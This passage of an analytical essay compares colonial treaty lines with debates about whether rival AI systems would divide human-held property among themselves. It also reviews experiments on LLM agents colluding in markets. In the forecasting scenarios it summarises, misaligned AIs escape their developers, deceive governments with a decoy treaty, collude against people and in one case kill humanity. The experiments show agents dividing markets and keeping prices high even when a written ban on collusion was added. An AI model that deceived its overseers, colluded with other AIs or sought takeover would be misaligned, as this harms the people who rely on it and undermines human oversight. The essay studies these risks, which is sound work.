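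The French offered to stay away from places that Spain or Portugal actually held. Alternatively, they suggested leaving the Indies out of the treaty and letting Spain punish any Frenchmen it caught doing wrong there. Philip rejected the first offer, and the treaty did not mention the Indies.

Historians have often written that the negotiators of 1559 also agreed orally that, west of the prime meridian and south of the Tropic of Cancer, the stronger side would prevail and violence would not break the peace in Europe. Later writers summed this up as "no peace beyond the line". Mattingly (1962), in *No Peace Beyond What Line?*, doubted that the negotiators had agreed on any such line.

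The surviving letters support his doubts. On 13 March 1559, three weeks before the treaty, Spain's negotiators wrote to Philip that they had warned the French not to come to the Indies. Even in peacetime, Spain would try to sink any who did and would not regard this as a breach of the treaty. The negotiators hoped to draft an article on the subject, but the treaty contains none. Their account does not mention a meridian or a tropic. A few years later, a Spanish official recalled that France had agreed that corsairs should be punished but would not give up lands that Spain did not possess, or let anyone deprive it of "the sea and sky".

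The line itself appears in later documents, including one from 1588 that mentions both the meridian and the tropic. In 1604 Henry IV of France wrote that the Spaniards had treated Frenchmen beyond the line as enemies since 1559, that the French had done the same in return, and that nobody had considered the peace broken. The two sides still disagreed about where the line was. Spain put the meridian in the Azores and France put it at Ferro, in the Canaries, so under Spain's version the peace covered a wider stretch of ocean, including part of the route home for its treasure fleets. Spain and France probably began in 1559 with a threat that neither side wanted to write down, and turned it into a custom by repeatedly declining to go to war.

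The German jurist Carl Schmitt, a former Nazi Party member, gave these lines a much larger role in *The Nomos of the Earth* (1950). He contrasted them with the line of Tordesillas, by which two Catholic crowns had divided land under a common religious authority. He argued that the later lines marked off a zone where Europeans could use force freely, and that this helped them limit their wars at home.

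Schmitt's argument requires a boundary that both sides recognised, and the French and Spanish did not have one. Wars in Europe did not stay small either, as the French civil wars, the Dutch revolt and the Thirty Years' War all took place in the century after 1559. A more modest version of his idea is easier to defend, namely that governments that wanted peace in Europe could overlook killings in America, as France did with those in Florida.

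### From silence to recognition, 1604–1670

England faced the same problem when it negotiated peace with Spain in London in 1604. James I's ministers offered to keep Englishmen out of places where Spaniards had settled. The Spanish negotiators insisted on excluding the English from all the Indies. Failing that, they wanted James to declare in writing that his subjects traded there at their own peril, but he refused. Both sides eventually agreed to allow trade wherever it had existed before the war, "according to the use and observance" of the old treaties, without deciding whether those treaties covered the Indies.

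Each government then claimed that the wording supported its position. Robert Cecil, James's chief minister, explained that princes often left such matters "to interpretation for saving reputation", so that a ruler could decline to fight over something without consenting to it.

Schelling's account of bargaining helps explain why Spain preferred silence to a small concession. Someone who has been demanding 60% can retreat to 50% and stop there, but if he retreats to 49%, his opponent will expect him to keep going. Total exclusion was a clear position, but if Spain had allowed trade in places it did not occupy, it would have had to argue about every harbour, and its rivals might have expected it to retreat further.

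Philip III's ambassador in London urged him to destroy the English colony in Virginia before it grew. Philip did not, partly because the colony looked likely to fail on its own. Virginia was also far from the silver route, and an attack would have risked the new peace with England. Philip's father had treated Florida very differently, although Spain's claim to both places rested on the same bull.

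Spain went a little further in its twelve-year truce with the Dutch in 1609. The Dutch could not trade in places Spain held overseas without permission, but they could trade with other rulers who allowed it. The negotiators wrote this without using the word "Indies". In the Treaty of Münster in 1648, Spain recognised Dutch independence and agreed that each side would keep its overseas possessions and stay out of the other's.

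England captured Jamaica from Spain in 1655. Its governor, Thomas Modyford, licensed privateers against Spanish ships and towns, and argued that the island would not be safe until Spain recognized England's right to it by treaty. The privateers kept raiding despite a general peace in 1667. In 1668 Henry Morgan sacked Porto Bello, in Panama. In April 1669 Spain's queen regent ordered her governors to make war on the English south of the Tropic of Cancer.

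By then the two sides had reversed the arguments of 1559. Spain argued that the peace of 1667 covered the whole world and that England owed it compensation. The English envoy, William Godolphin, replied that it did not cover America. Spain was weak and afraid of Louis XIV, who in January 1668 had offered to help England conquer the Spanish West Indies. England did not want a war that would hand its trade with Spain to the Dutch.

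In the Treaty of Madrid of July 1670, England and Spain agreed to peace "in America as in other parts of the world". England would keep forever the lands it then held in America, and neither side's subjects would trade in the other's ports without a licence. Both crowns would cancel their privateers' commissions, and a private crime would not count as a breach of the peace. Godolphin reported that the treaty "pierceth generally the hearts of the people" in Spain. Morgan still sacked Panama City in January 1671. England brought Modyford home as a prisoner and later arrested Morgan, but it knighted Morgan in 1674 and sent him back to Jamaica as lieutenant governor.

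None of these treaties gave the inhabitants a right to keep what they held. In them, Spain gave up its claim to a monopoly under the bull and recognized its rivals' possessions, one rival at a time.

### Which conditions mattered?

Admitting new powers seems to have reduced disputes over ownership. Spain did not recover Jamaica, and England had a reason to restrain its raiders once it held territory that others might attack. The two countries went to war again in 1739, mainly over trade and Spanish searches of British ships, which the treaty of 1670 had not settled.

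Clear signals also mattered. Rivals could recognise a fort more easily than a meridian, and could apply a rule based on what each side currently held more easily than one based on a distance of 370 leagues. Where claims overlapped and neither side could tell what the other would defend, conflict followed. In the early 1750s Britain and France both sent expeditions and built forts in the Ohio valley to strengthen their claims. The dispute led to a major war that neither seems to have wanted.

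The cost of war restrained crowns more than it restrained their subjects. Exhaustion kept France and Spain from a general war after 1559, but their captains went on killing each other at sea. Repeated dealings encouraged restraint only when each side had something to lose, as England did with its Spanish trade in 1670.

The evidence that having few claimants helped is weaker. The rule worked better between Spain and Portugal alone than it did after France, England and the Dutch began making claims. But the rule had excluded those three, and that may have mattered more than the number of claimants. Fourteen powers agreed on common rules at Berlin in 1885, when all of them had a seat.

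Showing that the rule caused any of this restraint is much harder. The 10 and the 16 are invented, and the game can fit almost any outcome with suitable numbers. A better test would be a case where a weak owner kept its land although a stronger latecomer wanted it. The Dutch were in that position and lost New Netherland, and Spain backed down at Nootka. Portugal did keep Brazil beside a more powerful Castile, but Castile was busy in Mexico and Peru.

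One of the best examples of restraint is William III's response to the Scottish colony at Darien, in Panama. The colonists settled there in 1698, on land that Spain claimed but had not occupied. William, who ruled both Scotland and England, let his English colonies refuse them food and help, and Spain forced them out in 1700. He may have been respecting Spain's claim. But he also needed Spain's goodwill, whether or not he thought its title was sound, because he was trying to negotiate a peaceful division of the Spanish empire with France before the childless Spanish king died.

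## Whether rival AI systems could divide human-held resources among themselves

Rival AI systems might one day have to decide what to do about the land, energy, computing power and capital that people hold. Like the European crowns, they might want a rule that keeps them from fighting one another. Writers on AI disagree about whether people would still own anything under such a rule.

### Why AIs might respect human property

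In *The case for AI property rights* (last revised January 2026), Guive Assadi argues that AIs would leave human property alone if they had their own. Assadi works at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI developers. He wants AIs with lasting goals to be able to earn wages, make contracts and own things. In his view, an AI that owned nothing would have little to lose by revolting, but one with savings and trading partners would be attacking the system that protected them.

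His example is Alaska, which is worth roughly a trillion dollars, excluding what the federal government owns. The other 49 states could amend the Constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and they would easily win a war. Assadi thinks the main reason they don't is that every other owner would wonder who was next, and people would stop working and investing. He compares this with Russia between 1918 and 1921, when the Bolsheviks nationalised industry and requisitioned crops. In AXRP's *48 - Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, an interview with Daniel Filan, he said industrial output fell by 80%, though two wars must account for part of that.

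Assadi's argument does not require AIs to like people or need anything from them. He imagines a time when people do no useful work and live on rents and dividends. Even a paperclip maximiser, a hypothetical AI whose only goal is to have as many paperclips as possible, might prefer to earn money and buy paperclips if it could not win a war alone.

The economist Robin Hanson made a related argument in a 2009 blog post, "Prefer Law to Values". He compared living among far more capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. A retiree cares less about the neighbours' values than about whether they obey laws that protect his savings. Hanson thought people could live well on their property if the robots kept the peace with people by the same law they used among themselves. The European crowns, however, had one set of rules for each other and another for the inhabitants of the lands they claimed.

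In "AI Rights for Human Safety", the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein start from relations between people and AIs, which they describe as a prisoner's dilemma. Kades's two settlers faced the same kind of problem when they tried not to bid against each other. Suppose, with invented figures, that peace is worth 5 to each side, a surprise attack is worth 8 to the attacker and 0 to the victim, and each side gets 2 if both attack. Both should then attack, and promising peace does not help because neither can rely on the other's promise.

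Salib and Goldstein would let AIs own property, make contracts and sue, so that humans and AIs could begin with small trades. If each future trade adds 1 to the value of peace, four trades raise it to 9, which is more than a side would gain from a surprise attack. A side that expects to be attacked should still attack, so the trades make peace possible but don't guarantee it.

Their solution works only while AIs want something that people sell. The Dutch East India Company treated the rulers of the spice islands as owners while it needed their signatures, and conquered the Banda Islands when the people there sold to others. Assadi's argument is meant to cover the period when AIs no longer need human labour.

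### Three rules that would exclude people

Assadi considers three alternatives to the present property system. AIs might recognise the property of a single dominant AI, of those AIs that coordinate much better than people can, or of all AIs but no people.

Assadi concedes that property rights would not restrain a single AI that could do everything for itself, because it would have no other owners to reassure. But he thinks such an AI is unlikely. It would probably have to come from a software intelligence explosion, in which AIs improve their own software faster and faster. In a model by Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth, whether this happens depends on *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of total research effort. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1.

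Assadi thinks there is about an even chance that *r* has been above 1 in recent years. But developers were also adding chips and data then. In an explosion there would be no time to make many more chips, and the AIs would have to produce their own data. He therefore puts the chance of an explosion at only 5 to 10%. He calls the estimates of *r* extremely noisy, and the 5 to 10% figure is his personal judgement.

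AIs might also coordinate well enough to act together against people. Assadi replies that even fully rational parties can fail to agree, because they have reasons to hide what they know and cannot always commit to keeping a promise. AIs could show each other their code, but neural networks are hard to understand even with full access. Two AIs could also build a "treaty bot", a third AI that enforces their agreement. But one of them might hide a back door in it, and the less capable one might not be able to check.

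He adds that better coordination does not usually lead to robbery. Amazon uses legal and software systems that a man selling ice cream on a beach might never understand, yet it does not take his stock. The example is weak because a government stronger than Amazon protects the seller. People would need similar protection from a group of AIs.

Finally, AIs might recognise each other's property because they are all AIs. Assadi asks why they would split along that line rather than into mixed groups of AIs and people. Countries often ally with unlikely partners. In the First World War, Britain allied with Japan against Germany, which allied with the Ottoman Empire. It is also hard to see how a property system that includes people would gradually become one that excludes them. Assadi thinks denying AIs rights would make such a split more likely, and cites the 1804 massacre of the French in Haiti,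 which followed a successful slave revolt.

Slavery is also evidence against him. Before the Civil War, white people in the American South enforced contracts and paid debts among themselves while owning almost four million Black people. Few of them had reason to fear being enslaved next, because the law based slavery on race. Exclusion can last a long time when everyone inside the system can see who is outside it, and AIs could easily tell people from other AIs.

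### The A, B and C example

Assadi expects many levels of AI. In his example, people are the weakest group, followed in order of capability by the A AIs, the B AIs and the C AIs. If the stronger AIs took everything people owned, the A AIs would see that they could be next.

Filan objected that the stronger AIs would have an obvious place to stop. The A AIs would still be doing useful work and people would not, so the stronger AIs could cut out only those who produced nothing. Assadi replied that the A AIs would also become obsolete one day and have to live on their savings, so they would not want a rule that allowed others to rob the unproductive.

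That answer works best if AI keeps improving. Filan asked what would happen if some AIs knew they would never be replaced. He imagined these AIs doing 60% of the work, weaker AIs doing 40% and people doing none. Assadi thought the weaker AIs might go on strike if the stronger ones robbed people. Filan replied that the stronger AIs could kill the strikers and run copies of themselves on the captured computers. Assadi said the weaker AIs could threaten to destroy those computers first, since a computer is easier to wreck than land. They agreed that the outcome depended on how well future computers would be protected, which neither of them knew.

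Filan also asked about animals. If people worried about setting a bad example for more powerful AIs, they might stop killing pigs, but few people reason this way. Assadi said most people have never thought about how AIs might treat them, whereas AIs will know that more advanced AIs are coming. He also said animals cannot bargain. He suggested, borrowing an example from the researcher Katja Grace, that people would hire ants to clean pipes if ants could understand the offer.

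AIs might likewise develop a way of coordinating that people could not understand, just as ants cannot understand wages. Assadi thought people could still take part in simpler kinds of trade, as the ice-cream seller does, provided they and the AIs had "originated in the same system of property rights".

Filan's strongest objection may be that a few thefts could start a chain reaction. He suggested each AI might have a 0.5% chance of taking some human property, and that the first theft would make others more likely. If 100 AIs decide independently, the chance that at least one of them steals is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 39%. With 500 AIs it is about 92%. Assadi shared this concern but said other AIs might punish the thief to protect the system. They would do so only if they thought stealing from people threatened the system.

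Assadi put the risk of human extinction or something comparable at roughly 5 to 10% if AIs had property rights, and perhaps twice that if they did not. He thinks much of the risk that would remain even with those rights comes from a single AI, or a tightly coordinated group, that rapidly overtakes everyone else.

### How two AIs could exclude people

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject this reasoning in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They doubt that rival AIs will form a lasting society, because one AI might dominate or several might merge. They also argue that people would not be safe even if such a society did last.

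Two AIs could agree to leave each other's things alone unless they negotiated a trade, without having to agree that most of the Earth belonged to people who could not defend it. Assadi expects an AI that robbed people to lose the trust of other AIs. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that nobody thinks a farmer is a thief because he takes eggs from his hen.

Let *H* be what an AI would gain by taking human property, minus any losses from fighting. Let *V* be the value of its secure dealings with other AIs, and *q* the probability that the theft would destroy them. The AI is better off leaving people alone if *q* × *V* is greater than *H*. If *V* is 100 and *H* is 10, *q* has to be more than 10%. Assadi thinks *q* would be high enough to protect people, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares think it would be close to zero.

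Growth somewhat supports Assadi's side of the argument. If AIs become so rich that human property is worth only 1 to them and *V* is still 100, any risk above 1% is enough to deter theft. But *q* could also fall as people came to seem less like the other owners. Experiments on present AI agents can test parts of this reasoning, but they cannot measure *q* for much more capable future AIs.

Yudkowsky and Soares also explain why AIs might trust one another without trusting people. The AIs might be able to inspect each other's minds for signs of dishonesty, or redesign themselves to make inspection easier. Two AIs could also jointly build a third to represent them both. People could not safely join such a project, because they could not tell an honest design from one that would cheat them.

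Assadi similarly says that a less capable party might be unable to inspect a treaty bot. He takes this as a reason to doubt that unequal AIs could make these agreements, while Yudkowsky and Soares use it to explain why people would be left out. Both arguments could be right if the AIs were close in ability and people were far behind.

Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate how unstable human ownership would be by imagining a city whose laws give mice most of the property and let them make the major decisions. They expect the city's human residents to end up in control, though nobody could predict exactly how. The comparison assumes a huge gap in ability from the start. Assadi considers a gradual change in which AIs first acquire property under human law and so have a reason to preserve that law. It is an open question whether they would still preserve it once the gap was as large as the one between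 people and mice.

### What the colonial cases suggest

Assadi also argues from colonial history that conquerors seldom took everything. Some Indian royal families kept their lands throughout British rule, and the rulers of Hyderabad lost theirs only in 1948, after independence. He also cites Tlaxcala and the Aztec royal family. But a ruling family could keep its wealth while ordinary people bore the burden, as happened in Tacuba.

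The Cherokee matter more to his argument. Assadi says Thomas Jefferson encouraged them to adopt modern farming so that they would need less land and could give up the rest. Andrew Jackson's government later broke its treaties with them and forced them west to what is now Oklahoma. Assadi considers this unjust and also irrational, because it gave other Native nations a reason not to trust the United States and made the wars with them worse.

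But Jefferson's policy gave the Cherokee little security either. In 1802 his government promised Georgia that it would end Native claims to land there. The following year he wrote privately that he would be glad to see influential Native people fall into debt at government trading posts, because they would then sell land to repay it. Assadi told Filan that the plan was economically rational and involved a "semi-coerced sale". That supports Filan's suggestion that AIs might take some of what people own even if it would be foolish to take everything.

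The Cherokee also understood the property system that failed to protect them. By 1828 they had farms, a written constitution and a newspaper. In 1832 the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force in their territory, but Georgia began giving their land to white citizens by lottery that same year. The lottery did not make white Georgians so afraid of losing their own property that they stopped buying land or investing in it.

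Assadi accepts that Britain's seizure of Tasmania in the nineteenth century was a nearly complete expropriation and probably a rational one. He attributes it to the enormous technological gap and the lack of a shared property system, and says there were no Tasmanian authorities to negotiate with. But a government agent, George Augustus Robinson, negotiated with the surviving groups in the early 1830s and persuaded them to move to Flinders Island. In 1846 some of them petitioned Queen Victoria, saying that they had given up their country by agreement, but the Tasmanians had no way to enforce it.

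### Two scenarios of a deal between AIs

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has published two fictional scenarios in which rival AIs make a deal. They illustrate how such a deal might work, but they are not evidence that one will happen.

*AI 2027* (Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a scenario with two endings. In the race ending, an American AI called Agent-5 and a Chinese one called DeepCent-2 are both misaligned. They agree to support each other against people, while each persuades its own country to build new weapons. In 2029 the two governments make peace and replace both AIs with Consensus-1, a successor that the two AIs designed together. It is supposed to serve both nations but pursues its designers' goals instead. It spreads its factories across the Earth and in 2030 kills everyone with biological weapons and drones because people are in its way.

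Kokotajlo and colleagues have since explained that when they published, they thought 2027 was the single most likely year for such advanced AI, though their median estimates were somewhat later. They also say they meant the scenario as a prediction, not a recommendation.

In the slowdown ending, a different American AI, Safer-4, serves the people who oversee it. DeepCent-2 secretly contacts Safer-4 and admits it does not care about China. They divide space according to their relative power, so Safer-4 gets most of it. They also write a decoy treaty for the public and build their own version of Consensus-1 to enforce both agreements.

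AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) describes the division in more detail. In its scenario, a misaligned American AI, Agent-4, escapes its developer and spreads to more than a dozen countries. It forms an alliance with Deep-2, a misaligned Chinese AI. Together they gain access to conventional and biological weapons, but estimate they have only a 10% chance of taking over the world. They then offer to leave the Earth to Elara-3, an aligned AI that works with the US government, in return for most of space.

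Elara-3 and the United States would probably win a war, but Elara-3 wants to avoid the deaths it would cause. It also prefers a small but certain share to the risk of losing everything. Agent-4 and Deep-2 use these preferences to get more than their strength alone would justify. Deep-2 gets twice as much as Agent-4 because it has more computing power and the trust of the Chinese government.

| | Race ending | Slowdown ending | 2026 scenario |
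|---|---|---|---|
| **AIs involved** | Agent-5 and DeepCent-2 | Safer-4 and DeepCent-2 | Deep-2, Agent-4 and Elara-3 |
| **Shares of space** | No division, because one successor pursues both AIs' goals | Most to Safer-4 and the rest to DeepCent-2 | 50% to Deep-2, 25% to Agent-4 and 25% to Elara-3 |
| **Governments that know the real terms** | None | United States | United States |
| **Who controls the Earth** | Consensus-1 | Safer-4 | Elara-3 |

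To make enforcement possible, the public treaty in the 2026 scenario requires countries to shut down about 90% of the world's AI computing power and cut the fast connections between many of the remaining chips. The connections stay cut for only a few months, until other ways of checking the servers are ready. The first new chips that can run only Consensus-1 appear by the spring of 2028, and the data centres gradually come back into use. By the end of that year, Consensus-1 runs on most of the world's AI chips. Only the three AIs and the highest levels of the US government know that Consensus-1 will also enforce the division of space.

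The scenario's lead author says the deal could just as plausibly have collapsed into war, and that he chose a successful deal partly because it was easier to model. Kokotajlo finds the story a little too fast and too optimistic. The lead author also took the idea of Consensus-1 from *AI 2027* after trying other endings that did not work, so the two scenarios' similar solutions are not independent evidence that AIs would choose such a solution.

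In a response to *AI 2027* on the forum LessWrong, Gatlen doubts that the AIs in the race ending could make their deal. A weaker AI could not be sure that a stronger one was designing their successor honestly. Combining their goals might also take so long that people noticed or a better AI appeared.

Gatlen suggests a lottery as a simpler alternative. Suppose a war has a 50% chance of destroying both AIs, a 40% chance of leaving Agent-5 in control and a 10% chance of leaving DeepCent-2 in control. They could instead agree to delete one of themselves at random, with an 80% chance that Agent-5 survived and a 20% chance that DeepCent-2 did. This would double each AI's chances of survival, but the loser would have to accept its own deletion, and no stronger party could enforce this.

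Most of what the AIs divide in the 2026 scenario is the universe beyond Earth, which nobody owns and which the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars countries from claiming. In this respect the deal resembles a grant of lands yet to be discovered, except that space has no known inhabitants. The Earth does belong to people, and Agent-4 and Deep-2 abandon the governments that trusted them by leaving it to Elara-3. Elara-3 later helps overthrow the Chinese Communist Party and other authoritarian governments.

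### Comparing the two kinds of rule

The part of the colonial rule that best fits AI is its membership test. Alexander VI protected only land held by Christian princes, and AIs could likewise protect only what other AIs held. Yudkowsky and Soares expect membership to depend on whether an AI can prove that it is trustworthy. Christianity also helped kings trust one another, since they confirmed treaties by swearing on the cross and a pope could excommunicate them. But Christianity protected Kongo's kings less as their kingdom weakened. If people found a way to prove their honesty to AIs, that proof might also protect them less as they grew weaker.

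Consensus-1 is more like a government over both rivals than an arbiter like the pope. Spain and Portugal had no such government. Alexander could not force Portugal to obey, and a king who disliked one bull could ask the next pope for another. Consensus-1 controls most of the chips that advanced AIs need, and its designers try to make its goals permanent. One reader who commented on *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control* expected it to protect ownership among people as well, using robotic police, but that would depend on what its designers had told it to enforce.

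The comparison with the Tordesillas line holds in principle, since AIs could also use any boundary they all recognised. But the shares in the 2026 scenario are less precise than they look, because a quarter of space could mean a quarter of the stars, of the matter or of the volume spacecraft can reach. Advanced AIs could measure distances far better than the pilots of 1494, but they would still have to agree on what to measure. Property on Earth would be easier to divide because governments and companies have already recorded who owns most of it.

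AIs would prove possession for the same reason the crowns did, to convince rivals, but they would need more than a flag or a fort. In the 2026 scenario, inspectors visit data centres, and tamper-resistant devices later check that nobody is using the servers to train new AIs. Each side has to show what it holds and also that it is not training new AIs, and the absence of training is much harder to observe than a settlement.

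AIs left out of a deal would have the same reason to reject it as France, England and the Dutch Republic had to reject the papal grant. Gatlen thinks *AI 2027* gives too small a role to other American AI companies, which could produce such rivals. The treaty in the 2026 scenario is meant to keep hidden computing power below 5% of the total, a degree of control that Spain never had over its rivals' shipyards. If the treaty failed, the excluded AIs might defend human ownership when that helped their own case, as Grotius defended Asian rulers' ownership against Portugal, but they might also abandon that argument once they had a share.

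People would start with more leverage than most inhabitants of the claimed lands had, because they run the power stations and chip factories and command the armed forces. In the race ending of AI 2027, Agent-5 delays an open coup because people could still switch it off. But it uses the delay to gain control of weapons and build a robot economy, and by 2029 people realise that they are obsolete. An agreement between the main AIs would also stop people from playing them against each other, as the Haudenosaunee had done with Britain and France until France gave up Canada.

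### People as makers, owners and clients

The inhabitants of Guinea and America had no say in how Europeans built their ships or chose their kings, whereas people build AI systems and companies own them. Developers can try to give an AI better goals, refuse to release it or shut it down, so they may be able to prevent a conflict instead of bargaining their way out of one. But a company can own an AI without controlling it. In the 2026 scenario, Agent-4 helps Chinese hackers steal a copy of itself while its developer still legally owns it.

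Assadi's proposal would give up some of this ownership. People could keep their land and companies, but the AIs would no longer be anyone's property. Filan asked why a company would then pay to build one. Assadi suggested that it could receive a share of the AI's wages, or train the AI to hand them over voluntarily. Filan replied that a company able to train an AI to do that could also train it not to harm people, which would make property rights much less important. Assadi answered that the first AIs may be easy to align but later ones may drift away from the first ones' goals, and that property rights would then be a second safeguard.

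AIs would also begin under the same laws as people. Europeans arrived in America with their own laws, whereas AIs already work for companies that use human courts, contracts and bank accounts. This favors Assadi's side, because AIs that wanted to exclude people would have to break up a system they relied on. But a shared legal order did not protect the Guaraní, who were subjects of the Spanish king when he gave their land to Portugal.

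Some people may also have an AI that bargains for them. In the 2026 scenario, Elara-3 represents the United States and its allies, tells the White House about the whole deal and secures a quarter of space for them, which makes the scenario very different from a division among misaligned AIs alone. But not everyone has this protection. Deep-2 tells China only about the public treaty, and in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, DeepCent-2 agrees to let Safer-4 overthrow China's government in return for a few percent more of space.

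## What tests of present AI agents show about dividing and excluding

Researchers have tested several abilities that rival AIs would need for a deal. They have studied whether AI agents divide markets, keep prices high together, keep promises and prefer AIs' work to people's. The agents are large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, which read instructions and choose an action each round. None of these experiments had agents divide assets that people own. In most of them, the outsiders who might lose are simulated customers.

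### Dividing a market

Lin, Ojha and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*, set up a market in which two firms, each run by a copy of the same model, could make two products. In each of 50 rounds, the agents chose how much of each product to make. They could not send messages and did not know when the game would end. Each product's price was 100 minus half the total quantity of it made. In the main version, the first firm could make product A for 40 a unit and product B for 50, and the second firm had the opposite costs.

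These figures are enough to work out what the firms could gain from dividing the market. The first column below assumes that each firm makes whatever earns it the most, given what the other is making. In the second, each firm makes only the product that costs it less.

| | Competition | Complete division |
|---|---|---|
| Units of each product | 73.3 | 60 |
| Price | 63.3 | 70 |
| Each firm's profit per round | 1,444 | 1,800 |
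| Customers' gain from buying, compared with competition | 100% | 67% |

A firm could earn an extra 200 in one round by cheating and making 20 units of the other's product. But if the division then collapsed into competition, the firm would lose about 356 in every later round. Repeated dealings gave Spain and Portugal a similar reason to stay on their own sides of the line.

In one run with GPT-4.1, the agents divided the products completely, and customers' gains fell to about 73% of the competitive level. Lin and colleagues write that agents never returned to a product they had abandoned, which they attribute to fear of retaliation. But they print notes in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet considered going back, so the agents did not treat the division as permanent.

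Many of the six models tested divided the market, but only a few cut output enough to hurt customers. According to a later paper that repeated the experiment, firms in an earlier version often made about 80 units of one product and 5 of the other. At those quantities the price is 57.5, which is lower than under competition, and each firm earns about 1,438, slightly less than it would by competing. Two agents can therefore split a market without gaining anything or harming customers.

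The instructions did not mention collusion, but they said that making very little of a product, or even none, "may be justified" if this raised profits. That comes close to suggesting specialisation. The difference in costs also gave each firm an obvious product to choose, much as a river gave Schelling's volunteers an obvious boundary. But the agents still divided the market in a run where the costs were 49 and 50.

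Two copies of one model are not much like two rival crowns, but the later paper, *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), also paired models from different developers, using GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each run was scored from 0 to 4 according to how far the firms had specialised and come to dominate separate products. The mixed pairs averaged 3.2 and the identical pairs 3.0, so the agents did not need to share a developer to divide the market.

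Half of the 90 runs reached the top score, which the researchers call severe collusion. When they added a written ban on collusion to the instructions, 44.4% of runs still reached it, and GPT-5 Mini's average score rose from 2.9 to 3.6. In a third set of runs, software monitored the market, issued warnings and fined firms between 35% and 100% of a round's profits. Only 5.6% of those runs reached the top score.

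The improvement may be smaller than it looks, because the software fined firms for the same signs of specialisation that the researchers used to score them. An agent could have learned to avoid those signs while restricting competition in some other way. But the fines clearly changed what the agents did, while the written ban had little effect. The firms could not escape the fines, whereas no one could have made Spain or Portugal pay one. People could impose such penalties on AIs only while people controlled the markets in which the AIs traded.

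### Agreeing on a price without talking

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 rounds. The agents could see each other's past prices but could not communicate, and the researchers did not tell them that their competitor was an AI.

Fish and colleagues ran the experiment 21 times with each of two sets of instructions. One set repeated the instruction to focus on profit. The other included a reminder that a lower price usually sells more. Prices ended above the competitive level with both sets, but the first led to much higher prices and to profits close to a monopolist's. In a 2026 revision, the researchers report that the results also hold with GPT-5.2 and when the two sellers use different algorithms.

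High prices might last because each seller expects the other to punish a price cut. To test this, Fish and colleagues replaced some agents' notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and those agents then set higher prices. But the agents rarely wrote about price wars themselves, using the term in only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in their plans.

Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, tested punishment more directly. They copied a market partway through a run, forced one seller in the copy to cut its price by 10%, and compared the other seller's response with what it did in the original. If both sellers were charging 1.81, the first would drop to 1.63, and a seller that matched the cut would also charge 1.63 in the next round. A seller that maximized only its current profit would also lower its price, but by less than half as much.

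Of the nine models that Tran and Yu tested with instructions alone, only GPT-5.2 punished the price cut. It matched cuts almost exactly, although only two of its eight sessions had reached cartel-like prices. Most agents that wrote about price wars never started one. In several cases prices were high because the agent was following a crude rule of its own, not because it feared a rival.

Tran and Yu also trained a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, against different opponents. The model learned to keep prices high against an opponent that copied its last price, but it ignored price cuts by others. When trained against an opponent that cheated by cutting prices, it learned to match the cuts, and in four of nine training runs it matched them well enough to make cheating unprofitable. Both kinds of agent could earn the same profits when paired with copies of themselves, so profits alone are not enough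 to tell whether an agent would defend the arrangement.

When France tested Spain's claim to Florida, Spain fought. A rival that tested most of these AI sellers would have met no resistance.

### More sellers and different models

Adding sellers usually makes it harder to keep prices high. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports prices 36% above the competitive level with three patient AI sellers, 11% with four and 3% with five. Pairing a language model with an older kind of learning program prevented lasting coordination, because the program could not interpret the language model's pricing signals.

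However, in *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026), five firms run by GPT-4 held prices above the competitive level in all three experiments. The four largest firms, which together had 95% of the market, made less than they would have under competition. The smallest made more, benefiting from the others' restraint.

Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, compared markets of four sellers using the cheapest current models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek, with reasoning turned off or set to its minimum. He ran each of eleven combinations 20 times, with 200 rounds per run. The table shows seven of these combinations. A score of 0% means the sellers earned only the competitive profit, and 100% means they earned as much as a monopolist would.

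| Sellers | Share of the possible gain from collusion | Runs in which prices settled |
|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 79% | 19 of 20 |
| Four Gemini | 72% | 19 of 20 |
| Four DeepSeek | 24% | 14 of 20 |
| Four GPT | −15% | 0 of 20 |
| Two Gemini and two Claude | 92% | 20 of 20 |
| Two Claude and two DeepSeek | 33% | 16 of 20 |
| One of each | 2% | 5 of 20 |

The GPT sellers were not competing, despite their negative score. Their average price was 2.62, well above the 2.05 that a monopolist would charge. The higher price drove customers away, so the sellers made less money than they could have, and it left customers worse off than a monopoly would have.

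Gemini and Claude did best together, but the market with one of each model earned almost nothing from collusion. That last result is no longer statistically significant once Lee allows for having tested seven mixtures. Which models took part mattered more than whether they were different. Taken together, his mixed markets were not significantly less collusive than his markets of identical sellers, which agrees with what Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues found for pairs.

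Sellers running the same model also began in agreement without having to find a focal point, an advantage that rival claimants lacked. Every Gemini seller opened at exactly 3.00 and every Claude seller at exactly 2.50, in all 220 cases for each model. But in four of the 20 all-Gemini runs, the sellers stayed at 3.00 and each earned less than half the competitive profit, while describing the result in their notes as stable cooperation.

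After the first 30 rounds, Gemini and Claude sellers responded to a new undercut by lowering their own prices only about a fifth of the time. This fits Tran and Yu's finding that few agents enforce high prices. Because they rarely retaliated, some sellers could profit at others' expense. In mixed markets, DeepSeek earned the most, followed by Claude and then Gemini, although Gemini did the most to raise the price.

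In all these pricing experiments, a formula that turns prices into sales represents the customers. The agents did not decide to leave people out, because the researchers gave them no way to include anyone else. Customers could respond to higher prices by buying less, but the inhabitants of a claimed coast could not avoid the claimants by declining to buy from them. In Lee's market, about 2% of potential sales are lost at the competitive price and 24% at the monopoly price.

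### Price deals between vending machines

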